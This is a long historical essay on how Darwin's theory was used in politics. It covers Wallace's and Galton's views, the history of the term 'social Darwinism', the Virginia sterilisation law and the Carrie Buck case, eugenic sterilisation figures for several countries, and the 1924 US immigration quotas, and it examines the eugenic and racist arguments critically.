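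By 1890 Wallace doubted that children inherit what their parents have learned. The Swiss had practised rifle shooting for generations, yet they did not clearly outshoot British riflemen whose fathers had never held a gun. He concluded that education could improve individuals but not their heredity, so any lasting improvement of the race would need selection.

Wallace thought Galton's plan to pay the best young people to marry early was fairly harmless but ineffective. He thought nothing could be more objectionable than the American writer Hiram Stanley's proposal to have trained specialists regulate who was born. He called it a mockery to plan the improvement of the race while millions worked for a bare living and many women married only to support themselves.

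Wallace proposed that society first become equal, with everyone receiving the same education and an equal share of what the community produced, as in Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*. A woman who did not need a husband's income could then refuse any man who was idle, selfish or cruel, and such men would have few children. Wallace argued that women would also marry later, which was his answer to the Malthusian objection that a comfortable population grows too fast. He cited Galton's estimate that women who marry at 20 have about eight children for every five born to women who marry at 29.

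He also expected a surplus of men, which would give women more choice. About 4% more boys than girls were born, but more boys died young. In England and Wales in 1888, accidents and violence killed 4,158 males between the ages of 5 and 35 but only 1,100 females. A society that valued its workers' lives would prevent most of these deaths.

Wallace predicted that many independent women would choose not to marry at all. He did not notice that if their independence was partly hereditary, his scheme would make it rarer, along with the idleness of the men they refused.

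His equality also had a limit. People who could do little work would still receive a full share of food and comfort, but he expected public opinion to treat passing on a hereditary disease or deformity as an offence against society. He left the decision to individual women, though he wanted their education to prepare them for it.

Like Galton, Wallace chose his ideal person without regard to birth rates. He admired kindness and self-sacrifice, and he had encountered Robert Owen's socialism as a teenager in 1837, about twenty years before he thought of natural selection. He did not change his mind about eugenics. According to a Current Opinion review of his late book *Social Environment and Moral Progress*, he still rejected any direct interference with marriage and relied on women's free choice.

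### Common descent and slavery

Darwin proposed common descent as well as natural selection, and common descent could be used to support a different politics. Some American defenders of slavery claimed that human races had separate origins, which is false if all humans share ancestors.

Adrian Desmond and James Moore argued in *Darwin's Sacred Cause* (2009) that hatred of slavery helped lead Darwin to the idea of common descent. Darwin's relatives had campaigned against slavery for two generations. His grandfather Josiah Wedgwood produced the famous medallion of a chained man with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" In a notebook from the late 1830s, Darwin asked whether slaveholders wished to make the black man a different kind of being.

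The thesis is weakest in moving from what Darwin felt to how he reached his theory. In the *Origin* he argued for common descent from fossils, embryos and the birds of the Galapagos, and said almost nothing about humans. He also didn't need evolution to believe in one human family, since Genesis already traced everyone to Adam and many abolitionists relied on it. Desmond and Moore can answer that a scientist may keep his motives out of his book. The evidence clearly shows that Darwin hated slavery and saw how common descent bore on it, but it is much less clear that he would have missed the idea if he had cared less about slavery.

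Common descent takes away one excuse for slavery, but the conclusion that slavery is wrong needs a further premise, such as that nobody may own a being with plans of its own. Darwin already held some such belief before he had a theory. Common descent also makes horses our relatives, yet few people conclude that nobody may own a horse, and Haeckel accepted common descent but still ranked the races.

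### Britain in 1894

Radick lists five contributions to the debate that appeared in Britain in a single year.

| Author | Background | What he emphasised in evolution | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Drummond | Scottish preacher | Parents' care for their young | Altruism drives progress |
| Benjamin Kidd | Christian opponent of socialism | Competition between individuals | Competition must continue, and religion persuades people to accept it |
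| Karl Pearson | Secular socialist and mathematician | Competition between societies | Socialism can make a nation stronger |
| Kropotkin | Anarchist | Mutual aid | Free associations can replace the state |
| Huxley | Liberal critic of Spencer | The moral blindness of the struggle | Society should restrain the struggle |

Radick picked well-remembered works to illustrate how varied the debate was, so his list is not evidence of how common each view was. But it shows that educated people in one country could read much the same science and disagree about almost all of its implications.

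Kidd and Pearson make the most useful comparison, because both believed that progress required selection. Kidd feared that socialism would end competition within a society and so lead to decline. Pearson replied that competition between fellow citizens had contributed little to progress, and that a socialist nation would compete better against other nations. Evidence about past societies could in principle settle the factual part of this dispute, but not whether defeating other nations was worth the harm it caused.

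### Yan Fu and the survival of China

In China, evolutionary theory was received as a warning to a country that was losing wars. Yan Fu, a naval officer who had studied at Greenwich, published a Chinese version of Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* in 1898, three years after Japan defeated China. He added his own commentaries, in which he often defended Spencer against Huxley.

Yan Fu wanted to improve the strength, knowledge and morals of the Chinese people so that their country could survive among the empires that threatened it. He did not share Spencer's main concern, which was to keep the state from interfering with individuals. The philosopher Hu Shi, one of Yan Fu's readers, took his name from the phrase "survival of the fittest", and he had schoolmates who called themselves Natural Selection Yang and Struggle for Existence Sun.

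Darwin predicted that "civilised" races would replace the others. Yan Fu accepted a similar picture of the world, but he already wanted China to survive, and he used the theory as advice on how it could. He did not conclude that China deserved to disappear or that its conquerors deserved to win.

### An open theory or prior politics?

These disagreements have two obvious explanations. The logical one is that no fact about evolution entails a value, so people can combine the theory with liberty, equality or national survival without contradicting themselves. The historical one is that readers already held political views and took from Darwin whatever supported them.

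Both can be true, but they lead us to expect different things. Readers' conclusions usually resembled their earlier politics, and there would be no particular reason for that if the theory simply left the choice open. Marx was a communist before he read Darwin, and Wallace had encountered socialism long before he thought of natural selection. Galton is a partial exception, because he acquired a new duty. There may have been more exceptions among ordinary readers, since people who write political books tend to have firm opinions already.

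In Germany, socialists had been among Darwin's keenest supporters since the 1860s. In 1900 the arms manufacturer Krupp sponsored an essay contest on what could be learned from the theory of evolution about domestic politics and legislation. According to Radick, about sixty people entered. A handful took a socialist position and one a liberal position, while the rest wanted more state control of some kind.

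An arms manufacturer's contest may have put off some socialists. The biology had also changed. August Weismann had persuaded many scientists that parents do not pass on acquired traits, so they had to explain more of evolution by selection. But Wallace accepted Weismann's argument and declared himself a socialist at about the same time. The new biology therefore did not require the shift to the right, and the change in German politics is a likelier cause.

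Sumner described the fittest as industrious, Kropotkin as sociable and Wallace as kind. Each was describing the kind of person he already admired. This counts against the idea that accepting evolution forced people to reinterpret human worth in a particular way, since their views should then have converged.

The theory did influence which methods people thought would work. Once Wallace stopped believing that children inherit what their parents learn, he turned from education to women's choice of husbands as the way to produce the same kind of people.

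## Dates, word counts and surveys: new values or excuses for old ones?

If most political readers of Darwin were like Wallace, the theory gave them new arguments and methods for goals they already had. A few famous authors are too small a sample to show how common this was. The dates when the main policies first appeared are better evidence. Historians have also counted how often people used Darwinian language, and psychologists have surveyed people who hold similar beliefs today.

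### What came before 1859

In 1786 the English clergyman Joseph Townsend used a story about goats and dogs to argue against poor relief. A Spanish navigator left a pair of goats on the Pacific island of Juan Fernández, and they multiplied until food ran short. English privateers began to live off the goats, so the Spaniards put two greyhounds ashore to destroy them, and in time the dogs went hungry too. The weakest goats and dogs died first, and the most active survived. Townsend concluded that the food supply also regulates human numbers, and that the poor will not work if relief protects them from hunger. His story described scarcity, struggle and the survival of the vigorous 73 years before Darwin published the *Origin*.

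Malthus made a more systematic case in 1798, arguing that poor relief encourages people to marry when they cannot support a family, without adding to the supply of food. If the parish gives paupers more money, he argued, they bid against labourers for the same bread, the price rises, and some of the labourers become paupers too. Parliament made relief much harsher in 1834, and by 1842 Spencer was arguing that the state should not provide it at all.

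Darwin therefore did not create the opposition to poor relief, although his theory could still have strengthened it. He took the struggle for existence from Malthus, whom many defenders of free markets had also read, so their arguments would resemble Darwin's even if none of them had read the *Origin*.

Galton's eugenics came after the *Origin*, so the book could have caused it, and his letters suggest that it helped. But Plato had proposed in the *Republic* that rulers should secretly arrange matings between the best men and women, so people could think of breeding better humans without Darwin. Belief in evolution alone explains the movement's growth even less well. Most educated people in Britain and America had accepted evolution by about 1880, yet Galton had few followers before 1900, and eugenics became a craze in America only around 1915.

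Racial ranking was also older than the *Origin*. The American physician Samuel Morton ranked races by skull volume in 1839. The French aristocrat Arthur de Gobineau blamed racial mixture for the fall of civilisations in a long essay on the inequality of races, published between 1853 and 1855.

### Counting a name

For *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, Hodgson (2004) searched JSTOR, a database of academic journals, nearly all in English, for "Social Darwinism", "Social Darwinist" and "Social Darwinists". He found that only nine of more than 42,000 articles and reviews published before war broke out in 1914 used any of these terms. Over roughly the same period, 2,458 mentioned Darwin and 2,786 mentioned someone called Spencer.

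Only one of the nine authors, Collin Wells, endorsed social Darwinism. He told the American Sociological Society in 1906 that a race stays efficient only through "incessant struggle and ruthless elimination". Even specialists disagreed on what the name meant. The sociologist Lester Ward, who had agreed to comment on Wells's paper, expected it to be about wars between races and found that it was about eugenics. Bannister (2006) recounts in *Social Darwinism* that Ward compared himself to a widow who kept her husband's door-plate in case she married another man called John Brown.

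*Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) gives figures up to May 2007, which include the variant "social Darwinian". The rates in the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Articles and reviews using the term | Articles and reviews searched | Uses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1916 | 11 | about 203,000 | 5 |
| 1916 to 1943 | 49 | about 216,000 | 23 |
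| 1944 to May 2007 | 4,258 | 2,475,225 | 172 |

The number of uses rose 87-fold between the second period and the third, but scholars were also publishing far more, so the rate rose only about eightfold. The table's apparent rise before 1944 may not be real, because the early numbers are so small that the choice of journals makes a large difference. In Hodgson's smaller set of journals, the rate before the First World War was already about 21 per 100,000, nearly the same as Leonard's rate for 1916 to 1943.

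Both searches show that the term was rare before the Second World War and common afterwards. General readers also rarely saw it before the war. Bannister found it four times in the New York Times before 1940 and 75 times in the 1980s, when the Democratic presidential candidate Walter Mondale was campaigning for "social decency, not social Darwinism".

### Where the name came from

Leonard traced the English term "social Darwinism" to an 1877 article on the history of landholding in Ireland. The term became better known on the Continent, where the French anarchist Émile Gautier published *Le darwinisme social* in 1880. Gautier used it for people who cited Darwin to defend capitalist competition, and argued that a correct reading of Darwin supported cooperation. In 1904 the French sociologist Célestin Bouglé similarly defended democracy against writers such as Lapouge who claimed that biology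 had refuted it.

Few authors writing in English used the term "social Darwinism" until the 1920s, and most who did were attacking the idea that war between nations or races brings progress. Spencer and Sumner both opposed war and empire, so there was little reason to apply the term to them. In 1932 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons greatly widened it to cover attempts to explain society with Darwin's concepts. Hodgson thinks Parsons wanted to keep biologists out of sociology. In the journals Hodgson surveyed, the first item to call Spencer a social Darwinist was a 1937 review that reported the opinion of a Russian Marxist.

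The historian Richard Hofstadter set the modern meaning of "social Darwinism" in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). He argued that American businessmen and conservatives had found a scientific defence of free competition in Darwin and Spencer, and he made Spencer and Sumner his main examples. Nearly a quarter of the articles and reviews that Hodgson found using the term from 1944 to 1969 also mentioned the book.

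Hofstadter did not start the increase by himself, however. Hodgson found fewer than one use a year on average up to 1942, then 5 in 1943, 12 in 1944 and 16 in 1945. The first review of Hofstadter's book appeared only in December 1944, and without the reviews the counts still rise, from 5 to 9 and 9. The war against Nazi Germany had already made scholars more interested in the political abuse of biology.

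### Hofstadter and his critics

Leonard argues that Hofstadter disliked both free markets and biological explanations of society, and that Spencer and Sumner seemed to combine them. But many of the reformers Hofstadter admired for opposing free markets also relied on biology. Some supported eugenics, and Ward himself believed that conflict between races had driven human progress. Hofstadter recorded much of this, called it "Darwinian collectivism", and concluded that Darwinism was a neutral instrument that could support opposite ideologies.

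Hofstadter's readers mostly remembered the other half of the book. In a second search, Leonard found 4,236 items from after 1943 that used "social Darwinism" or a variant, and a third of them mentioned Spencer or Sumner. Only 14 used Hofstadter's terms for the individualist and collectivist kinds of Darwinism, and eight of those were reviews of his book.

The historian Robert Bannister became Hofstadter's most persistent critic. In *The Survival of the Fittest is our Doctrine* (Bannister, 1970), he examined the reformers from the 1870s onward whose complaints Hofstadter had used as evidence that conservatives were exploiting Darwin. The economist Henry Carey, for example, hated Malthus and favoured tariffs to protect American industry. He had nearly finished a book in 1872 when he read *The Descent of Man*, and he hurriedly added notes accusing Darwin's followers of wanting to crush the weak.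 He cited Darwin's worry about vaccination but left out his conclusion that we must go on helping the weak. Carey did not name anyone who had used Darwin to defend free markets, and neither did two other critics who made similar charges in 1879.

One of these two, the Harvard philosopher Francis Bowen, was a Christian who thought Darwinism false and irreligious. He nevertheless complained that the lower orders were having more children than the upper classes, called this a survival "of the unfittest", and urged wealthy and cultivated families to have more children. Galton and Greg expressed almost the same fear. Bowen did not want sterilisation, but his case shows that a person could worry about the wrong people multiplying without relying on Darwin's theory.

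The historian Donald Bellomy reached similar conclusions in a long 1984 survey of the subject. He observed that writers had always used the name for ideas they opposed, though not always the same ones. In a short article, *Social Darwinism*, Hodgson (November 2025) repeats the case that neither the doctrine nor its supporters were ever well defined.

### Did businessmen cite Darwin?

In 1959 the historian Irvin Wyllie tested Hofstadter's claim about businessmen by looking at how they defended themselves, and found very few who invoked Darwin. Leonard reports that they appealed much more often to religion, the common good, America's republican tradition and stories of poor boys who worked their way up. Their audiences already knew these defences, and a churchgoing public was more likely to welcome them than an argument from evolution. If Darwin had changed what businessmen valued, we would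 expect more of them to have mentioned him.

The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie is the best-known exception. In his 1889 essay on wealth, he wrote that competition may be hard on individuals but is best for the race because it ensures the survival of the fittest. As Bannister points out, Carnegie went on to recommend higher inheritance taxes and giving fortunes away, but he still offered the survival of the fittest as a reason to accept competition. He also recalled in his autobiography that reading Darwin and Spencer had freed him from theology, and that "All is well since all grows better" became his motto. A belief in automatic progress had replaced his belief in purpose. By then he had been in business for years, so the theory may have reassured him about a life he had already chosen.

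Sumner is a good test of whether someone can keep a conclusion after dropping an argument for it. In 1878 he criticised socialists for blaming society for hardships that, in his view, nature caused. The labour activist Phillips Thompson then dedicated to him a poem in which a tramp robs a political economist while quoting Spencer and Darwin. Sumner answered such critics with his remark about the survival of the unfittest, and even newspapers that usually agreed with him objected. According to Bannister, Sumner had dropped such phrases by the middle of the 1880s, and his best-known book, *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other*, does not mention Darwin, Spencer or fitness. He still opposed state aid as firmly as before, so he evidently did not need the phrases, though he may have dropped them only because they caused trouble.

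### A rare word and a common idea

People can hold an idea before it has a name. Hodgson and Leonard both accept that counting uses of the term "social Darwinism" cannot show how many people held the views we now call by that name.

A fairer count would include the phrases people actually used. Bannister (1988) still maintained, in the preface to the paperback edition of *Social Darwinism*, that defenders of free markets rarely used Darwinian language. He later changed part of this view after using searchable archives, where by 2006 he had found thousands of passages from 1870 to 1900 that applied "struggle for existence", "natural selection" or "survival of the fittest" to human affairs.

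Most of the passages Bannister sorted had little to do with politics. Writers used "survival of the fittest" about opera sets, yoga and the headdresses of Spanish women. A doctor in Buffalo used it to advertise his family medicine in 1878. In articles about industry, the fittest was usually the better machine or the more efficient firm. Bannister therefore kept his main conclusion, that few people used Darwin to defend ruthless capitalism. But even a small share of several thousand passages could be a substantial number, and he did not say how many he had sorted into each group, so we cannot tell from his essay how large the political minority was.

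Other historians object to counting phrases at all. Radick argues that social Darwinism belongs to the history of Darwinism, since Darwin himself moved easily from animals to human races. In a 1997 book, the political theorist Mike Hawkins looked for a general view of nature and human society instead of particular words. After reading an early draft of Bannister's work, Hofstadter told him that he was drawing finer distinctions than the people he studied had drawn. This is a good objection, because a mill owner who said that the weak must fail may have absorbed the idea from a newspaper without remembering where it came from.

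But a definition can be too broad. Bannister complained that the historian Greta Jones had defined social Darwinism so widely that it covered Parsons, who had used the term to condemn other sociologists. If everyone who thinks society has a natural basis is a social Darwinist, then Townsend was one in 1786, and the term no longer helps us see what Darwin changed.

Under a narrow definition, social Darwinists would have to judge policies by their effect on births, not on profits. Bannister found only a few American articles from before 1900 that took this approach, mostly by authors who feared that medicine and sanitation were keeping the unfit alive. These authors usually wanted more government control. By this definition, the early eugenicists were the true social Darwinists, and Spencer and Sumner hardly qualify.

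### Surveys of living people

Unlike historians, psychologists can ask people what they believe. Piotr Radkiewicz and Krystyna Skarżyńska, in *Who are the "social Darwinists"?* (2021), studied Polish adults who see society as a ruthless competition that the strong win. These people tended to admire power, feel hostile towards others and want to dominate them. Laurie Rudman and Lina Saud, in *Justifying Social Inequalities* (2020), treated social Darwinism as a belief that helps people justify inequality.

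The correlation in such findings may reflect rationalisation, with people who want to dominate adopting the belief that life is a jungle because it excuses them. But people who grow up with that belief may also learn to value dominance, or a harsh childhood could produce both. Someone can think that life is a jungle without having any opinion about Darwin, so these studies don't measure the influence of evolutionary theory.

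Stylianos Syropoulos and colleagues asked about evolution directly in *Bigotry and the Human–Animal Divide* (2022). They used representative surveys of about 60,700 people and online samples of about 2,800 more, across 45 countries. People who did not believe that humans evolved from other animals tended to be more prejudiced. In the United States, for instance, they were more hostile to black people, immigrants and gay people. Part of the link remained after the researchers controlled for religion and politics. Believing in evolution therefore does not generally lead people today to despise others.

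We can't infer people's motives in 1890 from any of this. Americans who reject evolution today often belong to conservative churches, so some of the link between rejecting evolution and prejudice may reflect religion rather than views about biology. In 1890 the theory was newer, biologists knew much less about heredity, and many respectable scientists told the public that evolution supported a ranking of races. The link could have been weaker then, or even reversed. To learn about motives in 1890, we need to compare the views of people from that time, such as Galton before and after he read the *Origin*, or Galton and Bowen.

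### Which groups were making excuses?

When writers who defended free markets used Darwin at all, they were mostly rationalising. Their case against poor relief was already more than sixty years old when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. Spencer had been making it in print since 1842, and Sumner kept his conclusions when he dropped the Darwinian phrases. Many of them sincerely believed their older arguments about work and property, but they used evolution to make a position they already held sound more scientific. Carnegie may have been a partial exception, and there were probably others among readers who never published.

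Eugenicists are harder to classify. Galton and Bowen both looked down on the people they feared would multiply, so this contempt did not depend on the theory. But Galton also claimed a duty to improve human heredity, which was more than an excuse for existing policy and attracted people who rejected Spencer's politics. The American economist Royal Meeker supported a minimum wage partly because it would put the least productive workers out of a job. The state could then support them and prevent them from having children. The British socialist Sidney Webb wrote that no consistent eugenicist could favour laissez-faire, because he must "interfere, interfere, interfere!"

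These reformers had a personal interest in eugenics. Many were academics who hoped to advise governments, and a society that managed human breeding would need experts. This may explain part of the appeal of eugenics, but it doesn't explain why they believed that heredity was what society should manage, a belief that required a theory. Eugenicists were therefore reinterpreting what people owe to future generations while also rationalising their choice of whom to look down on.

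Racial theorists have the weakest claim to have changed their values because of Darwin. They took over a ranking of races that Morton, Gobineau and many others had published before 1859. Some added a forecast, as the geologist Joseph Le Conte did in an 1892 book, published while he was president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which argued that black Americans were an inferior and doomed race. Bannister found that writers who predicted a deadly struggle between races usually went on to demand segregation or other government action. If natural selection really favoured white Americans, such action was unnecessary. The forecast was also wrong, since the black population of the United States grew from about 7.5 million in 1890 to 9.8 million in 1910. Anyone who truly judged races by their fitness would have had to count this growth in black Americans' favour.

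## Laws and sterilisation records: what eugenics did

Eugenics had few followers before 1900, partly because no government could yet carry it out. Leonard, in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*, quotes the historian Diane Paul's remark that eugenic legislation had to await "the rise of the welfare state". To sterilise asylum patients, a state needed asylums, salaried doctors and patient records. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Virginia's law is among the best documented because its supporters deliberately took it to the Supreme Court.

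### How the Virginia law worked

Albert Priddy, a doctor and former state legislator, ran Virginia's colony for epileptic and "feeble-minded" people near Lynchburg. Doctors used "feeble-minded" for people who scored badly on intelligence tests, whom they ranked, from lowest to highest, as idiots, imbeciles or morons. In practice they applied the label much more widely. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) shows from the colony's records that Priddy was preoccupied with women whose sexual behaviour he thought immoral.

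By the end of 1916 Priddy had sterilised twenty women, although no law clearly allowed it. One of them was Willie Mallory. Her husband George wrote to Priddy, demanding his daughter back from the colony and saying that he was as much a human being as Priddy was. Priddy threatened to have him arrested. When the Mallorys sued, a jury accepted Priddy's defence that he had operated for medical reasons, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed. Priddy kept sterilising women and from then on recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason.

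His first sterilisation bill received only one vote, and legislators laughed at it. In 1923, the governor told the state's hospital board that Virginia was desperately short of money. The board backed sterilisation as a way to let patients leave and support themselves, and the next bill passed with only two votes against. Lombardo concludes that the law passed more because of the budget than because of eugenic theory. The timing supports his conclusion, although the second bill also had a much better draftsman, the former state senator Aubrey Strode.

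The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to provide for the sexual sterilization of inmates* (1924) laid down this procedure:

1. The superintendent of a state institution decides that sterilising an inmate would be best for the patient and for society.
2. He petitions the institution's own board and gives the inmate at least thirty days' notice of a hearing. If the inmate has no guardian, a court appoints one for a fee of up to $25.
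3. The board hears the evidence, which may include the institution's own files. The inmate may attend and have a lawyer.
4. The board may order the operation if it finds that the inmate is insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic, and is likely "by the laws of heredity" to have "socially inadequate offspring likewise afflicted". It must also find that the operation will not harm the inmate's general health and will benefit both the inmate and society.
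5. The inmate has thirty days to appeal to the local circuit court, and can then ask Virginia's highest court to hear the case. Nobody may operate until the appeals are over.
6. A surgeon cuts the woman's fallopian tubes or the man's sperm ducts.

The superintendent who brought the case also supplied much of the evidence, and the board that judged it ran his institution, so the procedure was less careful than it looks. Sterilisation did not require the inmate's consent. For at least ten years, Robert Shelton acted as guardian for every colony inmate, sometimes for 25 of them at one hearing.

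Darwin had argued that a surgeon may harden himself because he is acting for his patient's good. The Virginia act seemed to meet this standard because it required that sterilisation benefit the inmate. The benefit it described was that a sterilised inmate could go free and earn a living, but she needed the operation for that only because the state would otherwise keep her locked up.

### Carrie Buck

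Carrie Buck was born in Charlottesville in 1906 and lived with foster parents from the age of three. She became pregnant in 1923 and later said that her foster parents' nephew had raped her. The foster parents asked a court to commit her as feeble-minded. In June 1924, after giving birth to a daughter, Vivian, she entered the colony, where her mother, Emma, was already an inmate. Priddy could now point to three generations of one family, and he chose Carrie's case to test the new law.

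In *Petition to Sterilize Carrie Buck*, Priddy (1924) gave Buck's mental age as nine, called her a "moral delinquent" and described her baby as mentally defective. He also claimed that she wanted the operation. When Strode asked her at the board's hearing whether she had anything to say, she answered that it was "up to my people".

Strode represented the colony at the trial in November 1924. He had drafted the act, borrowing from a model sterilisation law by Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York. Laughlin gave written evidence. He had never met any of the family and repeated descriptions that Priddy had sent him by post. His colleague Arthur Estabrook examined Vivian, who was not yet eight months old. The Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's *Buck v. Bell* includes a photograph Estabrook took the day before the trial, in which the foster mother passes a coin in front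 of the baby's face. Vivian did not follow the coin with her eyes, and Estabrook testified that she was below average.

Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. He had been Strode's friend since boyhood, and as a member of the colony's board he had approved Priddy's earlier sterilisations. In December 1925, while he was still representing Buck, he and Strode told the board that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead intended to lose.

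Whitehead could have found good evidence for his client. School records show that Buck reached the sixth grade, and the year before she left, a teacher described her conduct and lessons as "very good". Seven of Strode's eleven witnesses had either never met her or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Vivian later made the honour roll at school before she died of an illness at eight. School marks are a rough guide to intelligence, but much better evidence than a baby's reaction to a coin.

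In *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens for their lives, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered cutting the fallopian tubes. He concluded that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", although even Priddy had classed Buck and her mother as morons, not imbeciles.

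Holmes's comparisons of sterilisation to vaccination and military service don't work well. A vaccine usually protects the person who receives it, and the man who refused one in the case Holmes cited was fined five dollars. A country calls up soldiers to help it meet a danger, but Holmes treated Buck as the danger.

Holmes was judging citizens by what they gave the state or took from it, much as Galton had put a price on babies. People who did badly by this standard lost a protection that others kept, so human worth had come to depend on usefulness rather than biological fitness. The colony objected that Buck might have more children, which would have made her fitter in the biological sense.

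John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent, sterilised her on 19 October 1927, and she left the colony the next month. She married twice, and in later life she said she was sorry she could not have more children. The colony also sterilised her younger sister Doris, who said doctors had told her the operation was for her appendix. Doris learned about fifty years later that she had been sterilised.

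### How many people

The Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* lists 8,515 sterilisations in the United States from 1907 to 1927 and almost 28,000 in the following decade. The yearly average therefore rose from about 430 to about 2,800 once the Supreme Court removed the legal risk. Virginia alone sterilised about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

National totals vary. Lombardo cites nearly 60,000 sterilisations from 1927 to 1964, and the Claude Moore Health Sciences Library's later exhibit, *Carrie Buck Revisited and Virginia’s Expression of Regret for Eugenics*, gives more than 60,000. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000, about 20,000 of them in California. The starting date may explain some of the gap, since adding the 8,515 earlier operations to Lombardo's count brings it close to 70,000. All these figures probably omit operations that doctors recorded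 as ordinary treatment, as Priddy did.

Germany's sterilisation law of 14 July 1933 took effect in January 1934. It resembled Laughlin's model law. Virginia's law applied only to inmates of state institutions, but Germany's also covered people living at home. It listed conditions such as feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, epilepsy and hereditary blindness, and also included severe alcoholism. Doctors had to report patients who had them. A "hereditary health court" of one judge and two doctors decided each case, and the police could bring in anyone who refused the operation. In 1934 these courts decided about 64,500 cases and ordered sterilisation in about 56,200, or 87%. The historian Gisela Bock estimated in 1986 that Germany sterilised about 400,000 people by 1945, and that about 5,000 of them, mostly women, died as a result.

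Leonard cites more than 60,000 sterilisations in Sweden between 1941 and 1975, over 90% of them performed on women. This total includes women who wanted the operation. A Swedish government inquiry reported in 2000 that officials had forced about 21,000 people to be sterilised and pressed another 6,000 into consenting. It could not classify about 4,000 more.

Japan passed its main eugenic law in 1948, after the world had learned what the Nazis had done, and kept it until 1996. Official records show about 25,000 sterilisations on eugenic grounds, about 16,500 of them without consent. The other 8,500 people formally agreed, but many were patients in institutions who may have had little choice.

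The rates below are rough, because they divide each total by the population at a single date near the middle of the period.

| Country | Period | People sterilised | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to 1970s | 60,000 to 70,000 | about 50 | Operations recorded as medical treatment |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | about 400,000 | 500 to 600 | Wartime records and annexed territories |
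| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | about 63,000 | about 900, or 380 by force or pressure | How many people really consented |
| Japan | 1948 to 1996 | about 25,000 | about 23 | Whether formal consent was free |

Sweden's overall sterilisation rate is higher than Germany's, but it covers forty years, compared with about eleven for Germany, and includes operations that patients wanted. Sweden was a democracy throughout, so parliamentary government did not prevent large-scale sterilisation.

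### Who supported eugenics

Leonard calls eugenics "the broadest of churches". Its supporters included conservatives such as the lawyer Madison Grant, author of *The Passing of the Great Race*, and socialists such as Webb, Pearson and the playwright George Bernard Shaw. The feminist economist Charlotte Perkins Gilman and the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger also supported it. At Howard University, a historically black institution, the scholar Kelly Miller worried that professors were having fewer children than the average black family. Louis Brandeis, a hero of American progressives, joined Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*.

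Many who ran the programme were doctors. Joseph DeJarnette, who ran another Virginia asylum and testified against Buck, told the state's legislators in 1934 that the Germans were "beating us at our own game", as Cardinal News reports.

A list of people who supported eugenics shows how widely the idea appealed, but it is less useful for judging which policies each of them would have voted for. Someone who called herself a eugenicist might want better care for pregnant women, easier access to birth control, or compulsory sterilisation. Opposition came mainly from Catholics and from a minority of scientists and lawyers.

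Leonard argues that eugenics appealed to progressives because they thought that statistics could reveal the causes of social problems, that society mattered more than the individuals in it, and that trained experts should manage it. The economist Irving Fisher divided the world into the educated and the ignorant, and thought progress required the first group to dominate the second. Someone who supported regulating railways because of these beliefs could easily come to support regulating births too.

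The sociologist Edward Ross, who rejected Spencer's individualism, still warned of "race suicide", the idea that inferior groups were outbreeding superior ones. Webb gave a figure for this in 1907, repeating Pearson's claim that a quarter of English parents were producing half of the next generation. Those parents would have needed to have, on average, three times as many children as the rest. Webb presented the problem as one of arithmetic, but his target was partly ethnic, since he feared that the country would gradually fall "to the Irish and the Jews".

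### Minimum wages and the "unemployable"

American reformers supported minimum wages mainly because many people, especially women in clothing factories, could not live on what they earned. Some progressive economists, including Meeker, also wanted the least productive workers to lose their jobs.

1. Some workers produce little and accept very low pay.
2. Better workers have to compete with them, so everyone's wages fall.
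3. A legal minimum makes it unprofitable to employ the least productive workers.
4. Once they are out of work, the state can support them, separate them from other people and prevent them from having children.
5. The remaining workers then earn more, and the next generation inherits better qualities.

Suppose one seamstress's work brings in $8 a week and another's $6, and the law sets a minimum wage of $7. The employer can afford to keep the first but will dismiss the second. Economists today usually count her lost job as a drawback of the policy, but these reformers counted it as a benefit. They called people like her "unemployable", a class that Leonard reports included immigrants, black workers, people with mental disabilities and often women. The economist Henry Seager, who was active in both of the main reform organisations, wrote in 1913 that society should cut off undesirable lines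 of heredity by isolation or sterilisation.

The argument's weak point is the inference from low productivity to bad heredity. The second seamstress may be slow because she is ill or new to the work, and her children need not be slow. Employers also paid some groups badly out of prejudice, so a low wage is poor evidence even of low productivity.

Support for a minimum wage did not depend on this reasoning. John Ryan, a Catholic priest who advised the same campaign, argued in *A Living Wage* (1906) that workers have a right to decent pay because of their dignity as persons. He and Seager could support the same policy while disagreeing about what society owed to people who could not earn that wage.

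### The immigration act of 1924

In 1921 Congress limited yearly immigration from each European country to 3% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. The act of 1924 reduced this to 2% and moved the base year back to 1890, before most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived. Italy's yearly quota fell by 91%, from about 42,000 to under 4,000, while Germany's fell by 24%. The act also barred almost all immigrants from Asia.

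Eugenicists supplied evidence and proposals for the 1924 Immigration Act. The House immigration committee made Laughlin its "expert eugenics agent". In 1922 he gave it a count of foreign-born people in asylums, prisons and similar institutions, which he took to show that recent immigrants had worse heredity. But a smaller share of immigrants than of natives were children, who are rarely in asylums or prisons, and immigrants were poorer, so they relied more on public institutions. A committee of eugenicists led by Grant recommended the 1890 base year, and Fisher campaigned for the quotas. Calvin Coolidge, who signed the act as president, had claimed in 1921 that "biological laws" made Nordic people deteriorate when they mixed with other races.

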